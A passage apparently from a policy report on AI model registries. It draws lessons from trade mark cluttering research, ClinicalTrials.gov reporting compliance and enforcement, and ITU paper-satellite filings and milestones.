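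The researchers had no direct data on use, so they looked for indirect signs of over-claiming. UK firms registered their EU marks in about three classes on average and their UK marks in about two. Price was a likely reason, because EUIPO charged the same for one, two or three classes, while the UK office charged for each extra class. In opposition cases from before 2004, 29% of applications in two or three classes ended up limited or partly rejected, compared with 26% of other applications. This is consistent with some applicants adding classes they didn't need, although the gap is small.

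Pharmaceutical companies had a different reason to over-file. Medicines regulators may reject a name that a pharmacist could misread, so companies register several names for one product and use one that the regulator accepts. According to the 2015 study, this left about 6% surplus marks in the classes that these companies use.

The 2012 study also draws on a survey of 1,599 users of the EU system. Among trade mark owners, 21% thought that unused marks were a problem and 29% did not. The figures were 41% and 33% among all lawyers and agents, and 54% and 14% among those in the UK. Lawyers run the searches, so they may see a burden that their clients barely notice. Overall, von Graevenitz, Greenhalgh and colleagues found no strong evidence that cluttering had become systemic.

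About 1.25 million marks were in force in the UK, too many to check each one for use. The 2015 study by von Graevenitz, Ashmead and Greenhalgh instead compared European filings with the American register, which includes declarations of use. If a company files the same mark in Europe and the United States within six months, any extra goods on the European list are probably goods it doesn't sell. The study compared the lists by counting words, characters and separate terms.

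For registrations between 2008 and 2012, the median list of goods and services within a class had 25 words at EUIPO and 16 in the United States. Among matched pairs in which the owner had filed first in the United States, the typical European list was longer in every class. According to the study's summary, EU marks cover 50% more goods and services than identical American ones.

That 50% is a rough figure, because a longer list isn't always a broader one. American examiners often insist on specific terms, so "confectionery" might become "chocolate ice cream", which covers less but adds a word. This would hide part of the gap. Other results fit the theory less well. The median American list shrank by only a word or two after filing, so if declarations of use explain the gap, they must do so mainly by discouraging companies from filing long lists. Companies that filed first in the UK, where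 the office rarely questioned an applicant's stated intentions, had longer lists in the United States than at home. Many EU lists are probably too long, but we can't tell from the study how many of the listed goods nobody sells.

Survival rates are a second clue. Owners renewed about 57% of the EU marks due for renewal in 2012. In the United States, only about a third of marks last ten years, because more than half lapse when the first declaration of use is due. Some of those owners had presumably stopped using the mark, but others may have forgotten the extra deadline.

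### The 2016 fee reform

In March 2016 the EU ended its three-for-one pricing, which let researchers see what owners would do when a free class began to cost money. These were the fees for filing online:

| Classes | Application, before | Application, after | Renewal, before | Renewal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €900 | €850 | €1,350 | €850 |
| 2 | €900 | €900 | €1,350 | €900 |
| 3 | €900 | €1,050 | €1,350 | €1,050 |
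| 4 | €1,050 | €1,200 | €1,750 | €1,200 |
| 5 | €1,200 | €1,350 | €2,150 | €1,350 |

Before the reform, 34% of applications covered exactly three classes, more than covered one or two. Afterwards the share fell to 19%, and one class became the most common choice. This before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes from the same period, but it is hard to think of another reason for a sudden drop at exactly three. Many applicants had evidently been adding a second or third class because it was free.

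Von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers ran a stricter test by checking whether owners narrowed their marks at renewal. They used 43,515 renewals of marks filed in two to five classes between March 2005 and March 2007. Each mark came due ten years after filing, so some renewals fell just before the reform and others just after. The owners had chosen their classes a decade earlier, when they could not have known the new prices.

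Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another that the reform should have affected less. Dropping the third class of a three-class mark used to save nothing and now saved €150, so owners of these marks had a new reason to narrow them. Five-class marks served as the comparison group. For marks filed in 2006, owners narrowed the following shares:

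| Classes originally registered | Renewed before the reform | Renewed after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 7.7% |

The effect on three-class marks is their own change minus the change in five-class marks:

(4.6 − 1.7) − (7.7 − 9.1) = 4.3 percentage points.

The estimate is 4.0 points, with a standard error of about one point, when all 43,515 renewals are included and the owner's country is adjusted for. Two-class marks, where dropping a class saved only €50, showed no clear change.

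Five-class marks aren't a perfect comparison group, because the reform also cut the price of renewing a fourth or fifth class from €400 to €150, which gave their owners less reason to narrow them. This makes little difference in the full sample, where narrowing of five-class marks fell by only about 0.3 points. It matters more for the 11,475 marks that von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers could match to American registrations. Their estimate for these is 6 points, but about 3.5 of those points come from a fall in narrowing among five-class marks, and narrowing of three-class marks rose by less than 3. Among the matched marks, the more classes the American version covered, the less likely the owner was to narrow the European one, which suggests that owners were mostly dropping classes they didn't use.

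Even after the reform, owners renewed about 95% of three-class marks unchanged. The rule set out earlier helps explain why. Hardly anybody checks an EU mark, so the expected penalty is close to zero and only the fee matters. The third class costs €150 for ten years, or €15 a year, which is easily worth paying for a class that might one day keep a competitor away. Having a lawyer check whether the company still sells anything in the class could cost more than €150. The total bill for three classes had also fallen by €300, so owners had no higher bill to prompt them to review the list.

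Von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers treat the 4% as a lower bound on the share of over-broad marks and think the true share is much higher. They are probably right, since about half of American audits lead to deletions or cancellation, although those audits test individual products rather than whole classes.

The same €150 fee had far more effect on new applications, where the share filed in three classes fell by nearly half. An applicant has to choose classes anyway, while an owner at renewal can pay to keep every class. Owners also let their least valuable marks lapse, so those that reach renewal tend to be worth more than €150. A registrar who wants to limit over-claiming with fees should therefore charge for breadth from the first filing, because charging later will remove only a little of what was already registered for free.

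### Refiling and the grace period

Owners of valuable names can avoid having to prove use by filing the same mark again. The copy counts as a new registration with its own grace period, so if the owner relies on it to oppose somebody else's application during that period, the applicant can't demand proof of use.

Suppose the owner of LUMO registered it in 2010 for clothes and lamps but has never made a lamp. From 2015, a lamp maker could defeat an opposition by asking for proof that the mark had been used for lamps. But if the owner registers LUMO again in 2015 and 2020, then until 2025 it always has a registration less than five years old, which the lamp maker can't get cancelled for non-use. Each new registration costs €900 in official fees, which is little for a company with a famous brand.

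Von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers collected 181,296 opposition cases from 1997 to 2017. In 57% of them, the opponent relied on at least one mark still in its grace period. By 2014, a third of all new cases combined a mark in its grace period with an older one, as one would expect from owners who refile. Thousands of owners did this, including Nestlé, Deutsche Telekom, Facebook and the Spanish retailer El Corte Inglés.

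A mark in its grace period isn't always a copy, since it may cover a new product or update an old logo. Von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers didn't try to separate these cases, so "refiling" in their results means relying on a young mark. As a more direct measure of copying, they report that 15% of the marks under five years old that opponents cited were national registrations of something EUIPO had already registered.

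Applicants won registration in 68% of cases. In a simple regression, their chance was about 4 percentage points lower when the opponent had a mark in its grace period. This comparison could mislead, because companies that keep refiling may also have stronger brands or better lawyers, and might have won more often anyway.

The study uses instrumental variables to separate the effect of refiling from that of a brand's hidden strengths. An instrumental variable affects whether an opponent relies on a young mark but has no other influence on who wins, so the researcher can look only at the differences in refiling that it predicts. The study's instruments were the opponent's past experience of opposition and refiling, and the age of its oldest marks. In the preferred versions of this method, a young mark cut the applicant's chance of success by 5 to 6 percentage points. If that is right, applicants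 lost about 5,000 to 6,000 cases over the two decades because of young marks (57% of 181,296, multiplied by 5% or 6%).

The instruments are open to doubt because they may affect the result directly, which an instrument must not do. A company that has fought hundreds of oppositions has probably learned to argue them well, and an old mark may win because the public knows it. The study's statistical tests found no conflict between the instruments, but such tests can miss a flaw that all of them share. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, since taking away an applicant's main defence ought to make losing more likely, but the exact size is less certain. In the raw figures, applicants did worst when one of the 300 most frequent opponents used a young mark against somebody who seldom opposed others. The busiest of those 300 had brought 932 cases.

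A challenger can get a refiled trade mark cancelled by showing that the owner acted in bad faith. In July 2019 an EUIPO Board of Appeal ruled against the toy company Hasbro over its repeat filing of MONOPOLY, after the firm Kreativni Događaji had applied to cancel the mark. Hasbro had argued in its evidence that refiling was widespread. A challenger has to bring each case, though, and showing that one mark copies another probably isn't enough to prove bad faith. Von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers doubt that such rulings will change much, because a big company can accept an occasional defeat and keep refiling.

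They question why an updated mark should get a new grace period for goods the old mark already covered. Limiting the grace period to newly claimed goods would remove most of the reward for refiling, without anyone having to prove the owner's motive. An AI registry might need a similar rule. If new models had six months before their first check, a developer could avoid every check by registering a slightly altered model as a new one every five months.

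### The Australian finding

Not all the evidence points to a serious problem. In *Does trade mark cluttering exist in Australia?* (2019), a study of the Australian register for its registrar, IP Australia, H. Zhang concluded that cluttering was "not unduly serious". According to the abstract, which appears in Barnold Law's *Trade Mark Cluttering and the DNS* (2019), outsiders had less than 0.1% of registered marks removed for non-use each year, and about 0.5% of marks in force may have been blocking other applications while out of use.

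The first figure is weak evidence because few people will pay to challenge an unused mark. Australia, like the EU, leaves such challenges to other businesses at their own expense, as Spruson & Ferguson's *Proposed measures to declutter the Australian Trade Marks Register* explains. By the same measure, the American register would look almost perfect, despite the problems audits found there.

The 0.5% figure is harder to dismiss because it concerns the harm that unused marks do, not just their number. A mark that sits unused for decades harms no one if nobody else wants the name. The figure probably still understates the harm, since a business that finds an unused mark in a search and picks another name never files the application that the mark would have blocked.

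The European and Australian results differ less than they seem to. Many owners of EU marks are regional firms with a few products, and von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers accept that light checking suits these firms. The problems the researchers identify are among owners competing for short, familiar words. By early 2020, marks beginning with "eco" had featured in 655 disputes at EUIPO and the EU courts, and marks beginning with "sky" in 513. An average over a whole register can be low even when a newcomer who wants one of these words faces a serious obstacle.

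The harm from false entries could be spread more evenly in an AI registry than in a trade mark register, because every inflated entry for a computing cluster distorts the national total, even if it obstructs nobody. Competitors would have little reason to complain about most of these entries, so a registrar could not rely on complaints to find them.

Zhang also reported signs that cluttering might get worse. Owners had renewed about 70% of marks at the first opportunity in the 1980s but only 50% in the 2000s, which suggests that more marks fall out of use within their first ten years. A growing number of marks were almost certainly stale because their owners had deregistered the business, yet these marks stayed on the register for an average of four or five years afterwards. Comparisons with other countries suggested that fees per class and proof of use both help reduce cluttering. In February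 2019 Australia began to let others challenge an unused mark after three years instead of five, according to Mondaq's *The highs and lows of the 2019 Australian IP Report*.

### SkyKick and the new British practice

One of the disputes over "sky" changed the law on over-broad claims in the UK. The broadcaster Sky sued SkyKick, a company selling email and cloud storage products, for infringing five of its trade marks. SkyKick replied that Sky had registered the marks for goods and services it never meant to sell. The High Court agreed that Sky had acted partly in bad faith and held the marks partially invalid. The Court of Appeal then found no bad faith over the goods and services Sky ultimately relied on, as Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court* (2024) recounts.

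In November 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal had been wrong to overturn the findings of bad faith, according to Hogan Lovells' *No more pie in the sky*. The judges unanimously allowed SkyKick's appeal in part, notes IPKat's *UK Supreme Court finally issues ruling on "bad faith" trade mark applications* (2024). A court can now infer bad faith from the length and breadth of a trade mark application's list of goods and services. Sky had relied on its full list until five weeks before the trial, when it narrowed its claim. The judges took this as strong support for SkyKick's argument that Sky was ready to use the whole list as a weapon, as Briffa's *Sky's the Limit* explains.

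The case also shows that a registrar can expect little from rivals acting alone. The dispute lasted eight years, longer than most small firms could have kept litigating. The two companies had settled by the end, but the Supreme Court gave its judgment anyway, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *Skykick v Sky* takes as a sign of how much the legal points mattered.

In theory, British law already dealt with this problem. Unlike EU applicants, those in the UK must state that they use the mark for everything on the list or genuinely intend to. But these statements did little because the office seldom questioned them, and the 2015 study describes experienced British lawyers as treating a claim somewhat wider than the strict truth as good practice.

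The UK office responded to the judgment on 27 June 2025 with its *Practice Amendment Notice 1/25*. Examiners had generally left bad faith for rivals to raise, but must now object to over-broad lists themselves, according to CITMA's *UK IPO issues new guidance on broad specifications following SkyKick v Sky* (2025). They will object to an application that covers all 45 classes, or everything in class 9 (which includes software and electronics), but won't automatically refuse every broad term, according to CMS's *The UKIPO issues new guidance for trade mark applicants*. Osborne Clarke advises applicants to be ready to give commercial reasons for a broad list.

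This moves some of the work from rivals to the registrar, at the stage when it takes the least effort. An examiner can notice a claim to all 45 classes in a few minutes, and the applicant, who knows the business plan, has to justify it. The check doesn't catch unjustified claims that look reasonable on paper. If a clothing company adds lamps to its list, the examiner can't tell whether it will ever make them, and a rival still has to wait five years before demanding proof of use.

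## ClinicalTrials.gov: a legal duty to keep entries current

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of medical studies, is a duty registry. Most sponsors of clinical trials file with it because they are required to, whereas trade mark owners choose to pay for registration. Researchers can measure it unusually well because anyone can download every entry with its dates.

The National Library of Medicine, a US government body, launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to help patients find trials of experimental drugs. Its purpose widened as evidence grew that companies were hiding unwelcome results. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine had increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, *Beyond Trial Registration*, 2005). If companies have to register trials before the results are known, outsiders can at least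 see when results are missing.

### Who must register

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, that made registration mandatory for many trials. eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), a regulation in force since January 2017, sets out which trials the law covers. Broadly, these are controlled trials of drugs, vaccines and devices that FDA regulates, apart from phase 1 drug trials (usually small early tests of safety) and small feasibility studies of devices. Each trial has one "responsible party", normally the sponsor (the organisation or person that started and controls the trial).

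The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must post a summary of the results within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement they need for the trial's main question. Sponsors can get extra time in some cases, such as when the FDA hasn't yet approved the product.

The legal duty to report does not apply to most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) report that the site held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024. They estimate that the duty applies to fewer than 15% of the studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

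Medical journals also enforce registration. Veeva's *Posting of basic results of clinical trials* notes that, under a 2005 recommendation of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, researchers must register a trial before the first patient enrols. Journals that follow the rule refuse to publish trials that break it. Sim and Detmer observed in 2005 that compliance had been incomplete even where local law required registration. A refusal to publish hurts researchers directly, because their careers depend on publications, and an editor can check compliance by comparing the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. However, some journals still publish unregistered trials.

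### Results on time, late or never

The first large test of the 2017 regulation came from three Oxford researchers, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded all 316,342 entries on 16 September 2019 and used software to pick out trials that the law covered and whose results were due. If missing information left a trial's position unclear, they excluded it. That left 4,209 trials:

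- 1,722 (41%) had results on time;
- 964 (23%) had results late;
- 1,523 (36%) had no results.

Some sponsors in the last group had only just missed the deadline and may have reported since, so fewer than 36% will never report. The share reporting on time had been flat since July 2018. It was lowest for trials sponsored by the US government, at 31%.

DeVito and Goldacre, in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, repeated the exercise in January 2021 and added other duties:

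| Duty | Trials | Share complying |
|---|---|---|
| Register within 21 days of the first enrolment | 27,645 | 88.4% |
| Confirm the entry within the past year | 16,709 | 75.6% |
| Request extra time before the results are due | 1,354 | 66.0% |
| Post results within a year | 8,863 | 39.5% |
| Supply the trial's protocol and statistical plan with the results | 5,449 | 99.1% |

The last row covers only trials that had already posted full results. Among trials that were due to report and had submitted nothing, 3.1% had any of these documents on the site. Sponsors almost never send the documents separately, though they almost always include them in a filing they are already making. An AI registrar could therefore ask for a full update whenever a developer files anything.

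By January 2021, 68.8% of the trials due to report had posted results, on time or late. FDA's own analysis, published in April 2026, found no results for 29.6% of studies that very probably fall under the law (FDA, 2026). That is close to the 31.2% missing in 2021, although King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that FDA didn't disclose which years it examined.

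Reporting was worse before the regulation. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that, in a 2015 study of 13,327 trials, only 13.4% had met the 12-month deadline. DeVito and colleagues warn that this study included trials the law didn't cover, because nobody could yet tell which ones it did. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a better definition of which trials are covered. A before-and-after comparison from January 2025, co-written by the FDA official Tidmarsh, also found that reporting rose after the regulation, particularly for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as Tidmarsh notes in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*.

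In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 completed trials on the site without results, about 90% of their trials old enough to have reported, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. US law covered only four of the 1,468 trials. Among trials the law does cover, roughly 30% are missing results, which suggests that the legal duty matters a good deal, though the universities may have reported some results elsewhere, such as in journals or on the European register.

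### Neglect or concealment

FDA leaders have explained the missing results differently. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time of the 2026 analysis, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable findings. Califf, who had led FDA a few years earlier, and his colleagues put more weight on confusion about the rules and note that some sponsors have gone out of business.

Much of the data is consistent with neglect. DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors with 11 or fewer registered trials posted 19.4% of their results on time, while those with at least 988 posted 66.5%. Large drug companies employ people to handle these filings, but universities often don't. In a survey published in 2018, only 35% of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

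However, while companies were more likely than other sponsors to report on time, their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. This could be because companies handle routine filings well but deliberately hold back a few, or because the overdue trials are mostly of abandoned products that nobody at the company still works on.

### The unused fine

The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 a day, which inflation adjustments had raised to $12,103 by 2019. (New York's frontier AI law also uses a daily penalty.) FDA must first send a preliminary notice ("pre-notice") asking the responsible party to fix the problem. If that fails, FDA can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, and the daily fine can begin only if the problem remains 30 days after that notice.

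By spring 2026, FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices but had never imposed a fine, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

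FDA has sent about 18 pre-notices a year, and in March 2026 it linked more than 3,000 trials to apparently missing or unfinished results. At that pace, an overdue trial has about a 0.6% chance of receiving a pre-notice in a given year. This is a rough estimate of the chance of detection in the earlier decision rule, under which a firm neglects a duty if complying costs more than the expected penalty. A sponsor that receives a pre-notice pays nothing if it files promptly, so a sponsor that cared only about money would wait for one before filing.

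Yet sponsors do report results for about two-thirds of their due trials, and for two-fifths they report on time. The decision rule leaves out a lot. Many sponsors seem to comply because the law requires it, because they have staff whose job it is, or because they worry about their reputation. A legal duty can therefore lead some sponsors to report without fines, but in this case thousands of results are still missing.

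The few letters FDA sends have worked well. Califf wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* in December 2023 that FDA had sent over 100 pre-notices, more than 90% of which led sponsors to fix the problem, and that it had resolved all five cases that reached a formal notice. The first formal notice went to Acceleron in 2021 over a trial, begun in 2012, of a scrapped cancer drug.

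FDA had no control group, so some of these sponsors might have filed anyway. It also chose which sponsors to write to, and has reason to skip firms that no longer exist. But few overdue trials get results in any given half-year without a letter, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a success rate above 90%. To explain why FDA hasn't sent more letters, its officials say that they concentrate on the trials that pose the greatest risk to public health and have other inspection programmes to run.

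Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned FDA to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. FDA agreed to the first request but refused the second, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. A formal notice already does lasting damage to a sponsor's reputation, because it stays on FDA's website and on the trial's entry even after the sponsor has corrected the problem, according to CU Anschutz's *Q & A* for researchers.

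### Reminders and public trackers

The best causal evidence is for the mildest remedy, email reminders. Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*, ran a randomised trial among people responsible for completed studies that had broken the reporting law. They emailed one group about the duty to post results. After six months, 24% of the studies in that group had results on the site, compared with 14% in the control group, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. Because the emails were assigned at random, the 10-point difference is good evidence that the reminders worked.

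The same article describes a 2023 study in which the German trial registry emailed researchers who had started a registration but not finished it. Five weeks later, 11% of them had completed it, compared with 4% of those who got no email.

On 30 March 2026, FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. If these work as well as the reminders sent by Maruani and colleagues, they should produce about 300 extra sets of results within six months. Reminders from the regulator may do better than those from academics, but even twice the effect would leave most of the results missing. FDA wrote to everybody at once, so it has no control group. A registrar could measure the effect of its own reminders at no extra cost by sending them in random order, a month apart.

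The evidence for public trackers is weaker. Since 2018 the Oxford group at the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science has run the website *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*. The site names the sponsor of each overdue trial, counts the days it is overdue and ranks sponsors by their record. It also keeps a running total of the fines the US government could have imposed. Goldacre argued for this kind of public audit in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), before the regulation existed.

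The tracker has had no obvious effect on punctuality. The share of trials reporting on time was 40.9% in September 2019 and 39.5% in January 2021. The share with any results rose from 63.8% to 68.8%, but sponsors in the second study generally had more time to submit late results. Reporting might have been worse without the tracker, but nobody has a comparison group to test this.

Europe looks more encouraging. The group found in 2018 that sponsors had complied with the EU's reporting rules in only 49.5% of cases, and launched a tracker there too. Campaigners used the tracker to press policymakers, who demanded changes, and research institutions then quickly improved their reporting. Publicity plausibly helped, but the tracker, the campaign and the political pressure came together, so it is unclear how much the tracker would have achieved alone.

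Outsiders could build these trackers only because the entries and their dates are public. The 2024 proposal for AI model registries would show the public only whether a model is registered, so nobody outside government could list developers with overdue updates. Publishing the date of each filing would make that possible without revealing anything about the model.

### Late registration and changed outcomes

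A trial's entry also protects against a subtler kind of cheating, in which researchers change the main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose they plan to test whether a drug reduces pain, find that it doesn't, and notice that the patients slept better. With enough outcomes to choose from, one will usually improve by chance. If the researchers can rewrite the entry to say that sleep was always the main outcome, the trial will look like a success even if the improvement was due to chance.

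The regulation requires every earlier version of an entry to stay public, so that a reader can see what the researchers first promised and when they changed it. The archive is useful only if the first version predates the data. DeVito and Goldacre found that 11.6% of covered trials missed the 21-day registration deadline, and half of the late ones were at least 111 days late. More trials break the journals' stricter rule, which requires registration in advance. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that 36% of the 1,091 trials it covered, which reached primary completion at seven California universities between 2014 and 2017, were not registered in advance.

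All these studies take their trials from the registry, so they cannot count trials that were never registered. They also provide little evidence about switched outcomes. DeVito and colleagues checked whether results were present and on time, so a sponsor who changed the main outcome but reported on time would count as compliant.

Sponsors can also game the deadline, because the one-year limit for reporting results runs from a completion date that they enter. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work as showing that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. It is hard to tell from an outdated entry whether the sponsor left it that way on purpose. The law partly addresses this by holding sponsors to the dates in their entries, even wrong ones, so a sponsor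 who forgets to correct a date can end up in breach. It does less about a sponsor who keeps postponing the date.

The California figures also show the limits of the journals' influence. The researchers published articles on 69% of the trials but posted summary results on the registry for only 46%. Posting results didn't count towards their careers as publishing did. Covered trials also met the registration deadline far more often than the results deadline. Incentives probably don't fully explain that gap, since registering takes less effort than writing up results and happens while the research team is still together.

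A journal checks registration once, near the end of a project, and has no stake in whether the entry stays current. The plan to let businesses use only registered AI models has the same weakness. Gatekeepers in AI could check repeatedly; for example, a cloud company could renew a developer's contract only if the developer had confirmed its registry entry in the past six months.

### Dates of last confirmation

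ClinicalTrials.gov entries have the date that such a check needs, called the "record verification date". For trials that began after the regulation took effect, the responsible party must renew this date whenever it reviews the whole entry, and at least once a year even if nothing has changed. Responsible parties must also generally update entries at least once every 12 months. Facts that patients or regulators need sooner have shorter deadlines: 30 days for a change in recruitment status, for the trial's actual completion date and for new contact details, and 15 days for a change in a device's approval.

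Without this date, a reader can't tell whether an old entry is still accurate or has been forgotten. The filing system also warns owners of neglected entries by marking them "Not Recently Updated", according to CU Anschutz's *ClinicalTrials.gov Tip of the Week*.

If an unfinished trial has passed its completion date and nobody has verified its status in two years, the site also warns the public by showing the status as "unknown". *Clinical Trials and Therapeutic Approaches for Healthcare Challenges in Pakistan* found this label on 208 of 2,564 trials (8%). Those 208 made up 23% of the 895 trials that had no final status such as "completed" or "withdrawn".

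A computer can apply the label using two dates, without anyone investigating the trial. The entry also stays on the site, so a sponsor can't get it removed by neglecting it.

Entries that haven't been updated for a long time seem more likely to be wrong. *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Data Source for Semi-Automated Point-Of-Care Trial Eligibility Screening* checked trials listed as open or about to open for completion dates that had already passed. It found such dates in 14% of trials of the cancer drug Gleevec, 15% for neuroblastoma, 19% for rheumatoid arthritis and 46% for cataracts. These entries had typically gone longer without an update than the others.

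The pandemic produced many more stale entries. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* followed 490 early COVID-19 trials from a World Health Organization database and classified the statuses of 66.7% as out of date after two years. That figure is probably too high because it includes every trial marked "not recruiting", which can also mean that a trial has finished enrolling patients. The finding that researchers had never updated 24.3% of the entries is firmer.

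The number of entries counted as outdated also depends on whether the count allows for reporting deadlines. *Computerized monitoring of COVID-19 trials, studies and registries in ClinicalTrials.gov registry* found 106 studies still listed as ongoing after their primary completion date, but only 12 after allowing for the 30 days that researchers have to report a change.

An AI registry could copy the verification date and the "unknown" label almost unchanged, but two years is far too long for models that developers may alter every few weeks. With the twice-yearly confirmations in the 2024 proposal, the registrar could mark an entry "unconfirmed" after seven months without one. It should do so regardless of the entry's completion date. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a trial that nobody has verified since 2022 does not get the "unknown" label if its sponsor entered a completion date of 2030. Under the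 same rule, a planned computing cluster with a distant opening date could also go unlabeled.

The date shows only that somebody confirmed the entry, which a busy employee can do without reading it. DeVito and Goldacre's 75.6% therefore measures how many sponsors renewed the date, and the share of entries that are correct could be lower. A registrar would still need to compare some recently confirmed entries with outside evidence, such as a developer's published description of its model.

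## Satellite filings and data centre grid requests: entries for things not yet built

A planned computing cluster is harder to check than a finished one, because an empty site may mean that the owner is running late or never meant to build. Two existing registries contain many entries for things not yet built. Governments file satellite systems with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, years before any launch. Developers ask electricity companies to connect data centres that they haven't built, sometimes on land that they don't yet control. Both are benefit registries, because an early entry reserves a place that somebody else may want.

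### Paper satellites

Satellite systems that use the same radio frequencies can interfere with each other. International Telecommunication Union (ITU) rules require governments to submit details of planned systems on behalf of the companies or agencies that will run them, so that operators can coordinate. In some frequency bands the earlier filing has priority. Because filing early carries little risk and waiting may mean losing the best frequencies, governments also file for systems that may never fly, known as paper satellites.

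In the 1980s and 1990s, Tongasat, a company acting for the government of Tonga, filed for positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. It then leased them to foreign satellite companies. These filings covered few satellites by today's standards, because each position holds only one or a few. The newer filings are for constellations, groups of satellites that orbit much closer to the Earth and work together.

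In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues (2023) searched the ITU's database for constellations of ten or more satellites. From January 2017 to December 2022, governments filed for more than 300 of them, with over a million satellites in total, more than 115 times the number then operating in orbit. The total depends heavily on a few entries. Rwanda's filing for the Cinnamon-937 constellation covered 337,320 satellites, about a third of the total.

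Falle and colleagues tried to exclude repeat filings for the same satellites, which is difficult when one company files through several governments. Norway, Germany and the United States all filed for SpaceX, and the United Kingdom, France and Mexico filed for OneWeb. Media reports linked Cinnamon-937 to a French company, E-Space, and in June 2023 France made a new filing for 116,640 E-Space satellites. It was unclear how many satellites E-Space now planned.

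Some of these plans will fail for ordinary reasons, such as lack of money or engineering trouble. But Falle and colleagues also suggest that companies and governments may file for more satellites than they intend to launch, to attract investors or to sell the rights later. Others may be claiming frequencies now in case they find customers for them, a practice called "spectrum warehousing". *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021), written for the European Southern Observatory, describes some ITU filings as "aspirational or strategic".

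It is very hard to tell these motives apart when a filing arrives. Falle and colleagues cite a burst of large filings in 2015, for OneWeb, SpaceX and three other companies, as possible over-filing. By July 2023, SpaceX had about 4,500 Starlink satellites in orbit and OneWeb had about 630. An ITU official who had rejected the filings that seemed implausible in 2015 might well have rejected these two companies' filings.

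Companies also split their filings. SpaceX's second-generation Starlink constellation was filed with the ITU in about 22 parts. The ITU limits the radio power a constellation may produce, to protect geostationary satellites from interference, and it has found that some operators split filings because the whole constellation would exceed the limit. As of 2023, the ITU advised against splitting but had not banned it. A developer who divides a training run among cloud providers to stay below a compute threshold is using the same method.

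Companies can also avoid scrutiny by choosing which government to file through. Some governments charge less, ask fewer questions or reveal less about the company behind a filing. Falle and colleagues compare this to flags of convenience in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with lax enforcement. The researchers don't accuse the smaller countries of bad faith, since filing gives a country like Rwanda or Solomon Islands a way into a growing industry.

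### Fees, due diligence and deadlines at the ITU

The ITU has tried four remedies, including charges to recover the cost of processing filings, which its Council introduced in 1997. Falle and colleagues report that these charges eventually partially curbed speculative filings for geostationary orbit, but they give no figures. Member states rejected proposals for fees meant to discourage over-filing. A charge that only covers the ITU's costs may deter someone who wants to lease out a single orbital position, but it is tiny compared with the possible value of frequencies for 10,000 satellites.

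Also in 1997, a World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments revise the ITU's rules, introduced "due diligence" requirements. Governments had to name the companies that would build and launch the spacecraft. This is sensible because a serious project will need both contracts anyway, while a speculator would have to find a manufacturer willing to be named. But the requirement doesn't cover all frequency bands, and Falle and colleagues report no measured effect. Because the charges and the due-diligence rules date from the same year, it is also hard to tell which caused any fall in geostationary filings.

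A third remedy is a deadline for "bringing into use". *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a study of satellite interference with radio astronomy, explains that operators have seven years from the date of filing to get a first satellite into orbit. A filing that misses the deadline lapses, which removes projects that never launch anything. For a long time, however, one working satellite was enough to keep a claim to a constellation of thousands.

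The 2019 conference closed this loophole with staged milestones for large constellations in the main commercial bands:

| Years after filing | Share of the constellation that must be in orbit |
|---|---|
| 7 | At least one satellite |
| 9 | 10% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 14 | 100% |

An operator that misses a milestone keeps part of its claim, in proportion to what it has launched. If a company files for 10,000 satellites and has 400 in orbit after nine years, its entry shrinks to ten times that number, or 4,000. If it has 1,000 after twelve years, the entry shrinks to twice that number, or 2,000. After fourteen years, the entry covers only the satellites it has launched.

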